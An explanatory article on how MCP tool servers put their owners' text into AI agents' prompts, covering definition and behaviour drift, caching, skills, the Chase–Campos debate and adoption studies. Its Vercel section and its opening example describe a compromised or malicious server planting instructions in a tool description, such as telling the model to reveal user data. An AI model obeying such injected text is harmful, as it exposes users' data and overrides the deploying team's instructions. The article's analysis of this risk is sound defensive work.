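# Standardised tool interfaces for AI agents and the control of prompts by outside providers

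## How a tool server's text becomes part of an agent's prompt

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI agents find and use software run by other people. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted it. A team that builds an agent can connect it to a calendar, a code repository or an order database without writing a separate connector for each, provided that someone offers a tool server for it, a program that presents the calendar or database to agents in the protocol's format. Every tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the agent's software copies into the text that the language model reads. This gives the server's owner some control over the agent's instructions. The owner can rewrite the description at any time, whether as routine maintenance or as an attack, without asking or telling the team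 that built the agent.

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. In a working product, most of the prompt comes from sources other than the user. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, followed by reference material and the conversation so far. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the application assembles the whole prompt again each time. Apart from what the model learned in training, that text is all it has to work with.

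*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one. With tool calls, the application carries out the steps instead. It adds to the prompt a list of functions and a note on what each does. To call a function, the model outputs a short structured message with the function's name and some arguments. The application, not the model, then runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and lets the model continue. An agent is a language model in this loop, calling tools until it reaches a goal or gives up.

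### From function calling to a shared protocol

In 2023, OpenAI offered two ways to put tool descriptions into a model's prompt. With function calling, developers described their own functions in a structured format and sent the descriptions with each request, so the developer wrote everything the model read about a tool. With ChatGPT plugins, an outside company published a file describing its plugin, and ChatGPT added the description to the prompt. Both methods tied a connector to one vendor's products. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) addressed the resulting duplication, in which every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Connecting five applications to twenty data sources could require a hundred connectors, but with a common protocol it requires five clients and twenty servers.

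Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026 Anthropic's own directory listed over 950 servers, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP saved labour, but it also changed who writes the tool descriptions. Under function calling, the deploying team (the people who build or run the agent and answer for what it does) wrote them and kept them in its own code, whereas under MCP the server owner writes them and the team's software fetches them while it is running.

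### One exchange, step by step

The Agentic AI Foundation describes three pieces of software that take part. The host is the agent application a person uses, such as the Claude desktop program. A client inside the host maintains the connection to one server, which provides the tools. The current Model Context Protocol specification is dated 28 July 2026. In November, its maintainers announced on the protocol's blog that they are aiming to release the next version on 30 March 2027.

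A hypothetical furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers. Its orders are stored on an e-commerce platform, and a separate software vendor runs a tool server that searches them.

Until July, the exchange would have begun with a handshake in which client and server agreed on a protocol version and opened a session. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) records the removal of both the handshake and the session. Engineers call the new revision stateless because each request carries the version and the client's capabilities and does not depend on earlier requests. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products on release day, so handshakes did not disappear immediately. A client can first request more information through `server/discover`, which every server has to answer. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) specifies that the answer contains the protocol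 versions and features the server supports and, if the owner wishes, guidance for the model. The answer should also include the name and version number of the server's software. The protocol does not verify these, so a server can keep reporting version 1.0.0 however many times its software is rewritten.

Next the client asks which tools exist, with a request named `tools/list`. The vendor's server returns one definition:

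```json
{
  "name": "search_orders",
  "description": "Search a customer's orders. Returns the 10 most recent orders unless a start date is given.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The customer's account number"
      },
      "start_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Earliest order date, YYYY-MM-DD"
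      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types in machine-readable form, but it also contains a sentence about each argument for the model to read. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows further fields, including a display title, a schema for the output and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A tool definition has no field for the tool's version. It also lacks the protocol's dated releases and its minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

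The July revision forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections, but still allows the list to change over time and to depend on the caller's permissions. A test account and a live account with different permissions can therefore receive different tools from the same server at the same time.

What the application does with the definitions is largely its own affair. A guide by the conference organiser AI Engineer explains that it can adapt them to the tool format of whichever model it uses. Those formats differ, but the shop's model receives something close to this, with the shop's own instructions on top:

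```text
You answer customers of a furniture shop.
Do not ask customers for details that the order system holds.
The customer's account number is C-2291.
```

You can call these tools:

search_orders
  Search a customer's orders. Returns the 10 most recent
  orders unless a start date is given.
  customer_id (text, required): The customer's account number
  start_date (text, optional): Earliest order date, YYYY-MM-DD
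```

A customer now asks whether the lamp has shipped. The model's continuation is a call to `search_orders`, and the client sends it to the server:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_orders",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-2291" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the orders and returns the text "order 5571, floor lamp, shipped 14 May". The application adds this text to the prompt, and the model uses it to answer the customer.

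If the call had failed, the model might have read an error message instead. The specification separates errors in the request, such as an unknown tool name, from errors in execution, such as a past date where the tool needs a future one. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again, which means that server owners write error messages partly as instructions. The same chapter recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. That check doesn't cover the tool's description, which was in the prompt before the customer typed anything.

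### The owner rewrites a sentence

Suppose the vendor finds that open-ended searches are slowing its database. One afternoon an engineer there replaces the second sentence of the description. The name, the arguments and their types stay as they were, and every call that worked in the morning still works. The next time the shop's application builds a prompt from a fresh tool list, the tool section begins like this:

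```text
search_orders
  Search a customer's orders. Ask the customer for a start
  date before searching.
```

The shop has not changed or deployed any code, but its prompt has changed since last week's tests. The prompt now contains the shop's rule against asking customers for details that the order system holds and, a few lines below, an instruction to ask for one of those details. If the model follows the new instruction, it will ask the customer who wanted to know about a lamp a question about dates. The vendor in this example was only looking after its database, but a malicious server owner could use the same kind of edit to add instructions that the user never sees.

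If the shop ran the server on its own machines from a downloaded package, the server's text would change when a person or an automatic updater installed a new release. The text on the vendor's hosted server can change without the shop installing anything.

### When the new text arrives

How soon the shop's agent receives the new sentence depends on how long the client keeps its copy of the list. Since July every `tools/list` response has to include a number called `ttlMs`, a time to live in milliseconds. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client that received the list at time *t* may treat it as fresh while

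now < *t* + ttlMs.

The specification's examples use 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. If the shop's client fetched the list at 14:00 and the vendor edited the description at 14:02, prompts would contain the old description until 14:05. The new one would appear the next time the client needed the list for a prompt. Long lists arrive in pages that expire separately and are not guaranteed to match, so a single prompt can combine definitions from before and after an update.

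The number is only a hint. An owner may change the tools before the time is up, and a client may keep using an expired copy if it cannot reach the server. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, part of the documentation for the official Python toolkit, lets the client decide whether to honour the number, and the toolkit's servers send zero by default, which makes the list stale on arrival. Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) explains that cache hints and a fixed order of tools let clients store the catalogue and keep "upstream prompt caches stable". This is meant to reduce costs, since model providers commonly charge less for the start of a prompt if they have already processed it, and tool definitions tend to be near the start.

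A server can notify a client that its tools have changed only if the server has declared that it sends such notices and the client has opened a long-lived stream and asked for them. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any type of notice that the client did not request. Even when these conditions are met, the specification only recommends sending the notice. A notice can also be lost if the stream drops, because the Python toolkit, according to its reference pages from Model Context Protocol, does not replay missed messages and leaves the client to subscribe and fetch again.

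The wording also leaves it unclear whether an edited description counts as a change. The tools chapter ties the notice to a change in "the list of available tools", while the chapter on subscriptions ties it to a change in tools. The specification's example message doesn't include a tool's name or any old or new text. When the client receives the message, it discards its stored list and fetches the current one. If the application does nothing more, the notice gets the vendor's new sentence into the prompt sooner, without anyone at the shop having read it.

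Clients may also fetch the tool list early when a call fails in a way that suggests their copy is out of date, for instance because the tool no longer exists or the arguments are no longer valid. Rewording a tool's description doesn't cause such a failure, so it doesn't trigger an early fetch.

Some applications give the model a search function over the tool catalogue and insert a full definition in the prompt only when the model has looked for something like it. An agent connected to a few dozen servers can have hundreds of tools, and including every definition would cost money on each request and crowd out other material. Engineers call this progressive disclosure, and the MCP project has a working group for it. It keeps most of the owners' text out of most prompts. But the wording of a description then also affects whether the model finds the tool, because the search compares the model's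 query with names and descriptions. If the vendor's edit drops the word "orders", the model may never find the tool.

### The other paths into the prompt

Tool definitions are the path that needs the least action from anyone, and a server owner has at least five others.

| Path | Who sets it off | When the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The client, whenever it fetches the tool list | At any time; the prompt changes after the next fetch |
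| Server instructions | The client, if it asks for them and the application uses them | At any time; the prompt changes after the next discovery request |
| Prompt templates | The user, for example with a slash command | At any time; the user gets the wording of that moment |
| Resources | The application, by its own rule or the user's selection | At any time; the prompt changes after the next read |
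| Tool results | The model, by calling a tool | With every call |
| Skills (instruction packages) | The application loads the summaries; the model or the user opens the rest | At any time; the prompt changes after the next listing or read |

Server instructions are guidance that a tool server may include in its response to `server/discover`. Model Context Protocol's reference pages for its official C# SDK suggest that a client could add this guidance to the system prompt. An application that does this puts the server provider's text in the same place as the application's own rules, where models generally give instructions the most weight.

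Prompt templates are ready-made requests that a user picks from a menu. The prompts chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification calls them user-controlled, but explains that this refers to who decides when to use one, "not who authors its content". The server defines the content as messages, each with the role of "user" or "assistant", so a template can enter the conversation as though the user had typed it or the model had already given that answer.

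Resources are files, database schemas and other reference material, and the application decides how to use them. It may list them for the user to choose from, or include some automatically. A server's owner can give each resource a priority between 0 and 1, where 1 means "effectively required", according to the Model Context Protocol's chapter on resources. If an application sorts resources by priority, the owner can influence which of their texts the model reads.

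Tool results can change more freely than anything else a server sends. The specification does not list them among the responses that carry caching hints, and a server can return different text for two identical calls made a second apart. Results may also contain images, audio, whole documents or links to further resources. If a server requires information from the user during a call, such as a GitHub username, it can return a question instead of a result, and the application asks the user that question.

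The July revision also deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server send its own prompt for the client's model to complete. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months.

### Instruction packages that come with the server

Skills are the newest way for outside text to enter a prompt, and they can carry far more of it than a tool description. A skill is a folder of instructions, mostly plain text files and sometimes scripts, that a model loads when a task needs it. In *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, Willison imagines a folder that turns a general model into a "data journalism agent", with notes on loading data into a database, publishing it online and finding the stories in it.

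An agent's users could always write or install such folders themselves. Smith (2026) reported in late November 2026, in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*, that Anthropic's latest MCP capabilities let tool builders deliver instructions with their integrations. The protocol's mechanism for this is the Skills extension, an optional addition to the core specification. The extension became final on 13 September 2026, according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol working group responsible for it. The group considered a new kind of object for skills but chose to serve them as resources, an approach the Agentic AI Foundation describes as shipping "the manual with the product".

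Arcade, a company that sells tool infrastructure for agents, described the exchange shortly before the extension became final, so details may have changed. The client requests a list of skills. For each one, the server returns an address, a short header with the skill's name and summary, a revision, and a manifest of its files with checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents, which differ if the contents do). The client fetches the files with the ordinary request for reading a resource. An early draft by the contributor pja-ant (2026) recommended that applications load the headers into the model's context and give the model a function for reading the rest. In such an application, the summary reaches the model without anyone asking for it, as a tool description does, and the full instructions follow when the model opens them.

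Skills have revisions and checksums, which tool definitions lack. An application that stores these values can detect that a skill has changed without comparing the full text. Because the server owner supplies them, a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the owner currently lists. To check that the file is still the one somebody approved, the application must compare its checksum with one stored at the time of approval. The documentation of mcp-use, a framework for building MCP software, advises applications to require the user's approval before activating a skill. This is only advice, because the working group's charter excludes mandates on client behaviour.

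Contradictions also become more likely as a prompt takes in more text from more authors. Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* gives the example of a server whose instructions specify JSON output while a skill specifies tables, so Claude "has to guess which one is right". It proposes that the server handle the connection and the skill handle workflow and presentation. A team that writes its own skills can keep to this division, but a team that takes skills and tools from several outside owners has nobody to enforce it.

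### Three places where a change can start

The vendor's new sentence about start dates is an example of definition drift, a change in a tool's name, description or schema after the deploying team adopted the tool. Anyone who kept the old `tools/list` response can find the edit by comparing it with the new one.

Behaviour drift is a change in what a tool does or returns while its definition stays the same. For example, the vendor might change `search_orders` to skip orders that have already shipped, assuming that most people ask about the ones that haven't. The description still reads "Returns the 10 most recent orders". The tool list has not changed, so the server has no change to report, and the agent tells the customer that there is no lamp on the account. An output schema would catch only some cases. A server that publishes one must return data that fits it, and clients should check that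 it does, but an empty list of orders still fits.

The change can also start in the API (application programming interface) that the tool server calls. Suppose the e-commerce platform starts to record every parcel as a separate order. `search_orders` now returns two lamps where the customer bought one, although the vendor has changed neither the tool's description nor the server's code. To the agent, this looks exactly like an edit to the server's behaviour, but the vendor may not know about the problem until the shop asks about it. A change in the API can also alter the definition, either because the vendor updates the description by hand or because the server generates its definitions automatically from the platform's documentation. Here the definition stayed the same, so a comparison of saved definitions would miss the second lamp, just as it missed the vanished one, although it would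 have caught the sentence about start dates within minutes.

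## The arguments for plug-in tools and for owning the prompt

The furniture shop could avoid the vendor's edits by writing its own connector to the e-commerce platform and describing the order search in its own words. A change in the platform's API could still cause problems, but no outside company could add a sentence to the tool's description. But the shop would have to build and maintain this connector and one for every other tool its agent uses, while other companies built nearly identical connectors for their own agents.

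### The sum behind the standard

Engineers call this duplication the N×M problem: N agents and M services need N × M custom connectors, but only N + M clients and servers once there is a standard. Metorial's *Why Your AI Agent Needs MCP (And When It Doesn't)* uses the example of 10 agents and 50 services, which need 500 custom connectors. With a standard they need 60 programs. (Metorial sells hosted MCP servers.)

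David Soria Parra created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers. In an interview for Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), he recalled the daily nuisance of copying text between Claude's desktop program and a code editor in 2024, because neither could use the other's features. The two engineers took inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which lets one language server work with any code editor that follows the protocol. Previously, the makers of each editor had to add support for each programming language separately.

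For N agents and M services, the standard needs fewer programs than custom connectors when (N − 1)(M − 1) is greater than 1. This is never true for a single agent. Connecting one to 50 services would take 50 custom connectors, or 51 programs under the standard (one client and 50 servers). A team with one agent still saves a great deal of work, but only because other people have written the servers and their descriptions. Leaving that work to others is also largely how the team gives up control of its prompt. Metorial itself advises against MCP for one or two simple integrations.

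The calculation also counts every possible pair of agent and service. If each of the ten agents used only five services, they would need 50 custom connectors, fewer than the 60 programs. This overcounting hardly matters for a server as popular as GitHub's, but it could matter for an obscure order database.

A more doubtful assumption is that a server, once written, suits every agent equally well. This is reasonable for code editors, which process a language server's answers by fixed rules, but an agent's model has to interpret a tool's description, and models differ. *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne's Microsoft Research presentation of work from summer 2025, cites OpenAI's advice to include sample tool calls in prompts for its chat models but omit them for its reasoning models. A server generally doesn't know which model will read its descriptions, so its owner has to choose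 one wording for all of them.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a client, a server and a custom connector all take the same effort to write, and that fitting one agent to one server takes a fraction *t* of that effort. The total with a standard is then

N + M + *t*NM.

With 10 agents, 50 services and *t* = 0.1, the total rises from 60 to 110 units. That is still far below 500, and the standard requires less work until *t* reaches 0.88. The integration argument can therefore hold even with a good deal of tuning. But tuning makes up 50 of the 110 units, and the deploying teams have to do that work and may have to repeat it when an owner rewrites a description.

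Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) says that without a common layer, each agent–service pair has its own login handling, tool descriptions and edge cases. Handling logins is much the same job for every agent, but it is less clear whether writing tool descriptions is too. Two colleagues at LangChain had already disagreed publicly about this.

### Chase and Campos

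On 8 March 2025 LangChain, which makes software for building agents, published a debate between its chief executive, Harrison Chase, and Nuno Campos, who led its LangGraph project. Chase (2025), in *MCP*, made a narrow case for the protocol, that it is useful "when you want to bring tools to an agent you don't control". People who use Claude Desktop, or a code editor with a built-in agent such as Cursor, cannot rewrite that agent, so without a common format they could not add a tool that its makers had left out.

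Chase also expected people who don't program to build agents this way, and compared MCP to Zapier, a service for linking applications such as email and spreadsheets. There are too many small workflows of this kind for anyone to build a polished agent for each. Soria Parra, MCP's co-creator, similarly says in *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025) that the protocol is meant to let people outside the original development team extend an AI application.

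Campos accepted that a user could swap a bad web search tool for a better one, but thought people were excited about MCP because they hoped to plug a single tool into Cursor and give it abilities its makers had never imagined. Campos thought this would mostly fail. In nearly every production agent Campos had seen, the developers had to fit the system prompt, and sometimes other parts of the architecture, to the tools. LangChain had offered a library of 500 interchangeable tools for two years, and Campos had rarely seen them used in production.

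In Microsoft's Magentic-One, which Easterbrook and Payne describe, an orchestrator agent hands out work to other agents that browse the web, write code or use a terminal. If the orchestrator sends a job to the wrong agent, the developers can add an example to its prompt or change the other agents' tools and prompts. A user who plugs a new server into a running agent usually can't do either.

Chase conceded much of this, saying "there is zero chance I would use MCP" for an agent Chase was building. The two therefore agreed about production agents but disagreed about how much the other uses were worth. Chase thought the long tail of small connections would be valuable, while Campos thought MCP could at best become another Zapier.

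### How the debate has aged

Campos supported the argument with a figure from LangChain's own benchmarks that is now out of date. Models failed to call the right tool about half the time, Campos said, even in agents built around those exact tools.

Campos did not name the benchmarks. The closest published match is LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025), from a month earlier. It tested an email assistant on 30 calendar tasks and 30 customer support tasks, running each task three times. To pass, the assistant had to make the expected series of tool calls and send an email that met the task's criteria, which is harder than choosing the right tool. With only the relevant tools and instructions, the best models passed 71% of calendar runs and 83% of support runs, while Llama 3.3 70B passed no calendar runs and 21% of support runs. Scores generally fell as LangChain added tools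 and instructions for unrelated work, and GPT-4o fell to 2% on the calendar tasks when it had seven areas of work to handle.

Tool use has improved a lot since then. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on real MCP servers. It marks an agent's final answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. Scale AI, which released the benchmark, reported 7.2% for GPT-4o, 44.5% for GPT-5 at its launch and 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. By June 2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* listed 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those two scores come from the developers' own test set-ups, so the difference between them means little, but the rise since GPT-4o is far too large to be explained by differences in set-up. Single calls succeed more often than whole tasks. Sam Morrow, who leads the development of GitHub's MCP server, estimated in April 2026 that more than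 95% of tool calls succeeded (*Scaling GitHub for your Agents*).

Chase bet that models would get better, and they did. That doesn't settle Campos's main point about the difference between an agent fitted to its tools and one that isn't. None of these scores come from testing both kinds of agent with the same model, and a better model could raise both. Campos also expected users to demand more as models improved. Dex (2025) similarly argued in *12 Factor Agents* that an agent that gets things right 90% of the time is still far from good enough for customers, and asked readers to imagine a web application that crashed on a tenth of page loads. Dex advised developers to "own your prompts" by keeping them in the code, testing them like code and knowing exactly what text the model receives. Dex was writing about agent frameworks that write prompts for developers, but a description written by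 a server's owner raises the same difficulty.

LangChain has moved towards MCP. In September 2026, *MCP in LangChain* (Runkle, 2026) called it the most popular way to connect agents to tools and announced that support for it had moved into the company's main package. The sample program fetches a server's tool list and passes it straight to an agent that the developer is building, which is the use Chase had ruled out. Anthropic also argues that production agents tend to end up using MCP, because they run in the cloud and have to reach other cloud systems that require a login. Both companies have a commercial interest in the protocol's success, and their reasons, which concern connections and logins, don't address Campos's objection about text.

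Some of Campos's technical complaints are also out of date. Campos wanted a stateless protocol and asked why a tool protocol should handle model completions. The July 2026 revision removed sessions and deprecated sampling, the feature that handled those completions. Campos also wanted MCP to make up for the loss of quality when someone plugs "random tools into an agent that knows nothing about them". A new message format can't do much about that. Server-supplied skills might help, but they add still more of the server owner's text to the prompt.

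Chase's later remarks, if anything, support Campos. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said that developers used to build the specifics of a task into an agent's code and are now moving them into its tools and instructions, in natural language. If that is right, more of an agent's design is now in the kind of text that a server owner can rewrite.

### Vercel's case against live definitions

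Vercel, a web hosting company that also makes a toolkit for building agents, applied this reasoning to production systems in September 2025. Its *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* starts from the fact that tool definitions are prompt text and can change without warning. An attacker who took over a server could add an instruction to a tool's definition telling the model to reveal user data, and in some frameworks the model would read that instruction even if it never called the tool.

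Most of Vercel's other complaints apply equally to honest servers. A server's owner may rename a tool, and the model then no longer calls it reliably. Owners write tool descriptions for every model and purpose, so a description may be too vague for a particular agent to use the tool at the right times. New tools can also bring powers that nobody approved, as when a server that could only read data gains a delete function.

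The danger of the delete function depends on the credentials the team has given the server. If those credentials only permit reading, the call should fail. Since January 2026, GitHub (2026) has hidden tools from users whose classic access tokens lack the necessary permissions. With its newer, fine-grained tokens, the server shows all the tools and GitHub's API enforces the limits. But many teams probably don't restrict access carefully. Morrow found that users' tokens were often long-lived and carried more permissions than needed, and that only about 17% of users turned on the server's read-only mode.

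Vercel's last complaint, about cost, has weakened the most. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and Vercel put the definitions on GitHub's server at about 50,000 tokens. Unblocked's *The 55,000-Token Problem With the GitHub MCP Server (and 4 Fixes)*, updated in September 2026, gives newer counts of about 55,000 tokens for all 93 tools but only about 4,200 for the standard set of 26. Those counts average roughly 590 tokens per tool for the full set and 160 for the standard set, so either the optional tools have much longer definitions or the two counts aren't quite comparable. Even so, anyone who keeps the standard set now pays a small fraction of what Vercel described. Loading definitions only when the model searches for them reduces the cost further, by at least 85% in Anthropic's tests.

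Vercel had a reason to stress the danger, because it was also promoting a program that copies tool definitions into a team's own code in the format of Vercel's toolkit. The mechanism Vercel describes is real, but the company gave no figures on how often such changes happen or cause harm.

### What a server owner can do better

Chase suggested in 2025 that a good server would probably have better tool descriptions than a user would write in a hurry. GitHub's experience makes this plausible. Its hosted server was handling about seven million tool calls a week by April 2026, so its developers can see how agents use the tools and where they fail. They also evaluate the descriptions. A team with one agent doesn't have that much traffic to learn from, and probably doesn't have the time for this work.

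An owner can also fix problems for users who would never fix them themselves. Morrow recounts that GitHub's server grew to more than 100 tools soon after its release in April 2025, and that agents became worse at using GitHub as a result. GitHub first let users choose which groups of tools to load. This took a small edit to a settings file, but hardly anyone made it, and Morrow's slide read "everyone used the default settings". So GitHub changed the defaults to suit the most common work, which cut the text loaded at the start by about 49%. Teams that had copied the old definitions into their own code would have kept loading the longer text until someone updated the copy.

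The same clean-up shows why a deploying team might object. In October 2025 GitHub (2025) merged six tools for reading pull requests (proposed code changes) into one called `pull_request_read`, with an argument that selects what to read. `get_pull_request_diff`, for example, became a setting of the new tool. GitHub told users that if a common tool was missing, it had probably been merged or dropped from the defaults. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) did the same to several tools for creating and editing issues.

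An ordinary program that called `get_pull_request_diff` by name would have stopped working, and an agent with a frozen copy of the definitions would have kept calling a tool that no longer existed. An agent that fetches the current list can read about the new tool and call that instead. This is an advantage of live definitions, and the online course chapter *Lesson 16* recommends MCP for tools that change often because "dynamic discovery handles changes automatically". But discovery updates only the server's part of the prompt. If the team's own instructions mention `get_pull_request_diff`, or its approval rules list tools by name, somebody still has to find and change those references.

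In its guidance for automated workflows, which SkillsMP reproduces, GitHub advises users to select whole groups of tools because individual tool names may change between versions. GitHub lists the automatic arrival of new tools as a benefit, while Vercel considers it a danger. GitHub's view seems right for a programmer exploring a code repository, since an extra tool is seldom a problem. A team that has promised its customers or its security department that an agent can do only certain things has more reason to agree with Vercel.

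### Is a tool server just another dependency?

The security writer Daniel Miessler argues in *MCPs are just other people's prompts and other people's APIs* that calling another company's API is nothing new, but that MCP adds somebody else's prompt in between, which can direct what the agent does next. Miessler says users can't see or audit this prompt. That is true when a server runs its own language model out of users' view, but it is too strong a claim about tool definitions, which the client receives as plain text and can record, although few users of a finished assistant will look at them.

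Miessler doesn't conclude that people should avoid MCP, and concedes that "we run other people's code all day long." This is the obvious reply to anyone who wants to own every word of a prompt. Nearly all software depends on libraries that strangers maintain. Teams accept the risk because they would otherwise have to write everything themselves, and they usually benefit from the maintainers' fixes.

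The comparison works quite well for a server that a team runs itself. GitHub publishes its local server in numbered releases, so a team can install version 1.4.0, test its agent and stay on that version until it chooses to upgrade. A hosted server is more like a web API. The provider can change either one at will, and companies rely on web APIs every day.

The comparison with software libraries is weaker for documentation. If a library's maintainer rewrites a sentence in the manual, programs that use the library run as before. A tool description is also a manual, but the agent reads it each time it works, so rewriting a sentence can change what the agent does. A provider that is careful never to break its customers' code may not think it needs to announce a clearer description.

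An update to a vendor's prompt text is also harder to check than an update to a library. When a library changes, a compiler and tests will catch many of the problems, and an engineer can read the new code for others. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Chase explained that an agent's logic is only partly in its code, so developers have to run the agent to find out what it will do. Someone at the shop could read the vendor's new sentence about start dates in a few seconds and still not know how often the model would follow it.

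Adding a tool can also change how an agent uses its other tools, whereas a library that a program never calls seldom changes how the program uses the others. The model chooses among all the tools in its prompt, and tianpan.co's *The Dependency Bomb in Your Tool Catalog* (2026) calls this choice "competitive, not independent". Suppose the shop adds a parcel carrier's server with a tool described as answering any question about a customer's delivery. The model might start to use it for questions that `search_orders` used to handle, even though the vendor of `search_orders` has changed nothing. Morrow warns of a similar effect within a single server: a description that developers improve in isolation can attract requests the tool should not handle, so they have to test the tools together. A server owner can test its own tools together but can't know which other servers a customer has connected,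 so only the deploying team can test the whole set.

### Extending an assistant and running an agent

Most of these objections carry less weight for someone adding tools to a finished assistant. Suppose an employee of the furniture shop connects the order server to Claude's desktop program to look up a delivery now and then. The employee can't edit the assistant's system prompt, and without the server would have to copy text between windows, as Soria Parra did. If the vendor rewrites a tool description and the assistant asks an odd question about dates, the employee can answer it or try again. Ordinary maintenance would rarely be a serious problem for this employee, though a malicious server still would be.

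The agent that answers the shop's customers is in a different position because the shop wrote its instructions, tested them with a particular set of tools and is responsible for the result. The customers don't know that a vendor's text is in the prompt and can't correct it. Unlike the employee, the shop can also write its own tool descriptions and still send the calls through the vendor's server. It would keep most of the saving from the N + M sum, since the vendor would still maintain the connection to the order system, but it would have to fit the tools to its agent and notice when the vendor's tools no longer matched the shop's descriptions.

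Many agents fall between the two, such as an internal assistant that one engineer set up and twenty colleagues now use. In 2025, Chase thought MCP was good enough for internal agents. That view is more plausible with today's models, but it gets weaker once the colleagues stop checking the assistant's answers or the company lets it act without asking them.

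## How portable tool servers have proved in use

The N + M sum holds only if one server works with many agents, and "work" can mean several things. The furniture shop's agent might connect to the vendor's server and receive its tool list. It might also send calls that the server accepts and answers. But it could still pick the wrong tool or misread the result, and then the customer would not find out where the lamp is.

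### Who has adopted the protocol

By December 2025 most of the best-known AI applications could connect to MCP servers. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code, and reported over 97 million monthly downloads of the official development kits. In July 2026 Model Context Protocol reported close to half a billion. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), in its November 2026 update, reported about 656 million downloads over 30 days and 64,935 servers in the official registry, the project's public catalogue.

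Cloud providers support the protocol too. AWS runs the July revision in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for hosting agents, and Microsoft uses MCP to connect tools to its Foundry platform. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, but it doesn't give the January number.

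Downloads are a poor measure of use, since an automated build that reinstalls the same kit every night adds about thirty downloads a month. Calls are a better measure, but the Agentic AI Foundation concedes that usage figures "can't show where calls fail". Heavy use also doesn't always involve outside providers. Uber's agents run more than 60,000 times a week, and the foundation reports that the company's gateway turns internal services into MCP tools, using a language model to draft the descriptions. Uber examines third-party servers much more strictly than internal ones.

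### Old and new versions side by side

The July revision removed the opening handshake, so a client that supports only the new version can't work with a server that supports only the old ones. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* says the ecosystem adopted the revision "almost immediately". GitHub had updated its server before the official release, and Cloudflare supported the new version on the first day.

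Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, found much slower change among servers in general. They drew 1,000 hosted servers at random from about 31,000 eligible entries in the official registry. They sent each address `server/discover`, which belongs to the new version, and `initialize`, which opened the old handshake. They supplied no credentials and called no tools. They tested on 24 October 2026 and repeated the test at the same addresses a month later.

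| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old handshake only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Neither: login required | 292 | 275 |
| Neither: unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Neither: other response | 42 | 57 |

Among the servers that revealed a version, the share with only the old handshake fell from 79.7% to 72.9%. In November, a client limited to the new version could have connected to at most 149 of these 549 servers, compared with 523 for a client limited to the old handshake. Wang and colleagues therefore advise clients to keep the old handshake as a fallback. Those 523 servers answered with four different old versions: November 2025 (338 servers), June 2025 (65), March 2025 (103) and the original from November 2024 (17).

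Few servers added the new version during the month. Of the 422 that showed only the old handshake in October and still reported a version in November, 27 (6.4%) also showed the new version by then, and none had dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain. Those sixteen and one other had required a login for `server/discover` in October, so they may have supported the new version already. Excluding servers that had blocked that request, the figure is 10 of 386 (2.6%). Another 77 old-handshake servers stopped reporting any version, 46 of them on one host where secure connections failed.

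These results are consistent with the foundation's account, which describes large companies that probably carry much of the traffic, whereas Wang and colleagues count every registry entry once. More than a quarter of the addresses required a login, as a server holding a shop's orders presumably would, and the test doesn't show which version those servers use. The slow change does little harm as long as clients support both versions. GitHub noted that the main official development kits remained backward compatible, so most server authors had nothing to change.

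### Servers that stop working

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked hosted servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months. They found the servers by searching Smithery, a site that lists and hosts MCP servers, for subjects such as databases, finance and gaming. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

The main failures were "Bad Request" (18.9%), meaning the server rejected the request as invalid, and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%), meaning the server's own program failed. Liu and colleagues attribute both to compatibility conflicts that arose as the software changed. The error codes alone don't establish this, because a server could also return "Bad Request" if its owner had started to require a setting that the test didn't supply.

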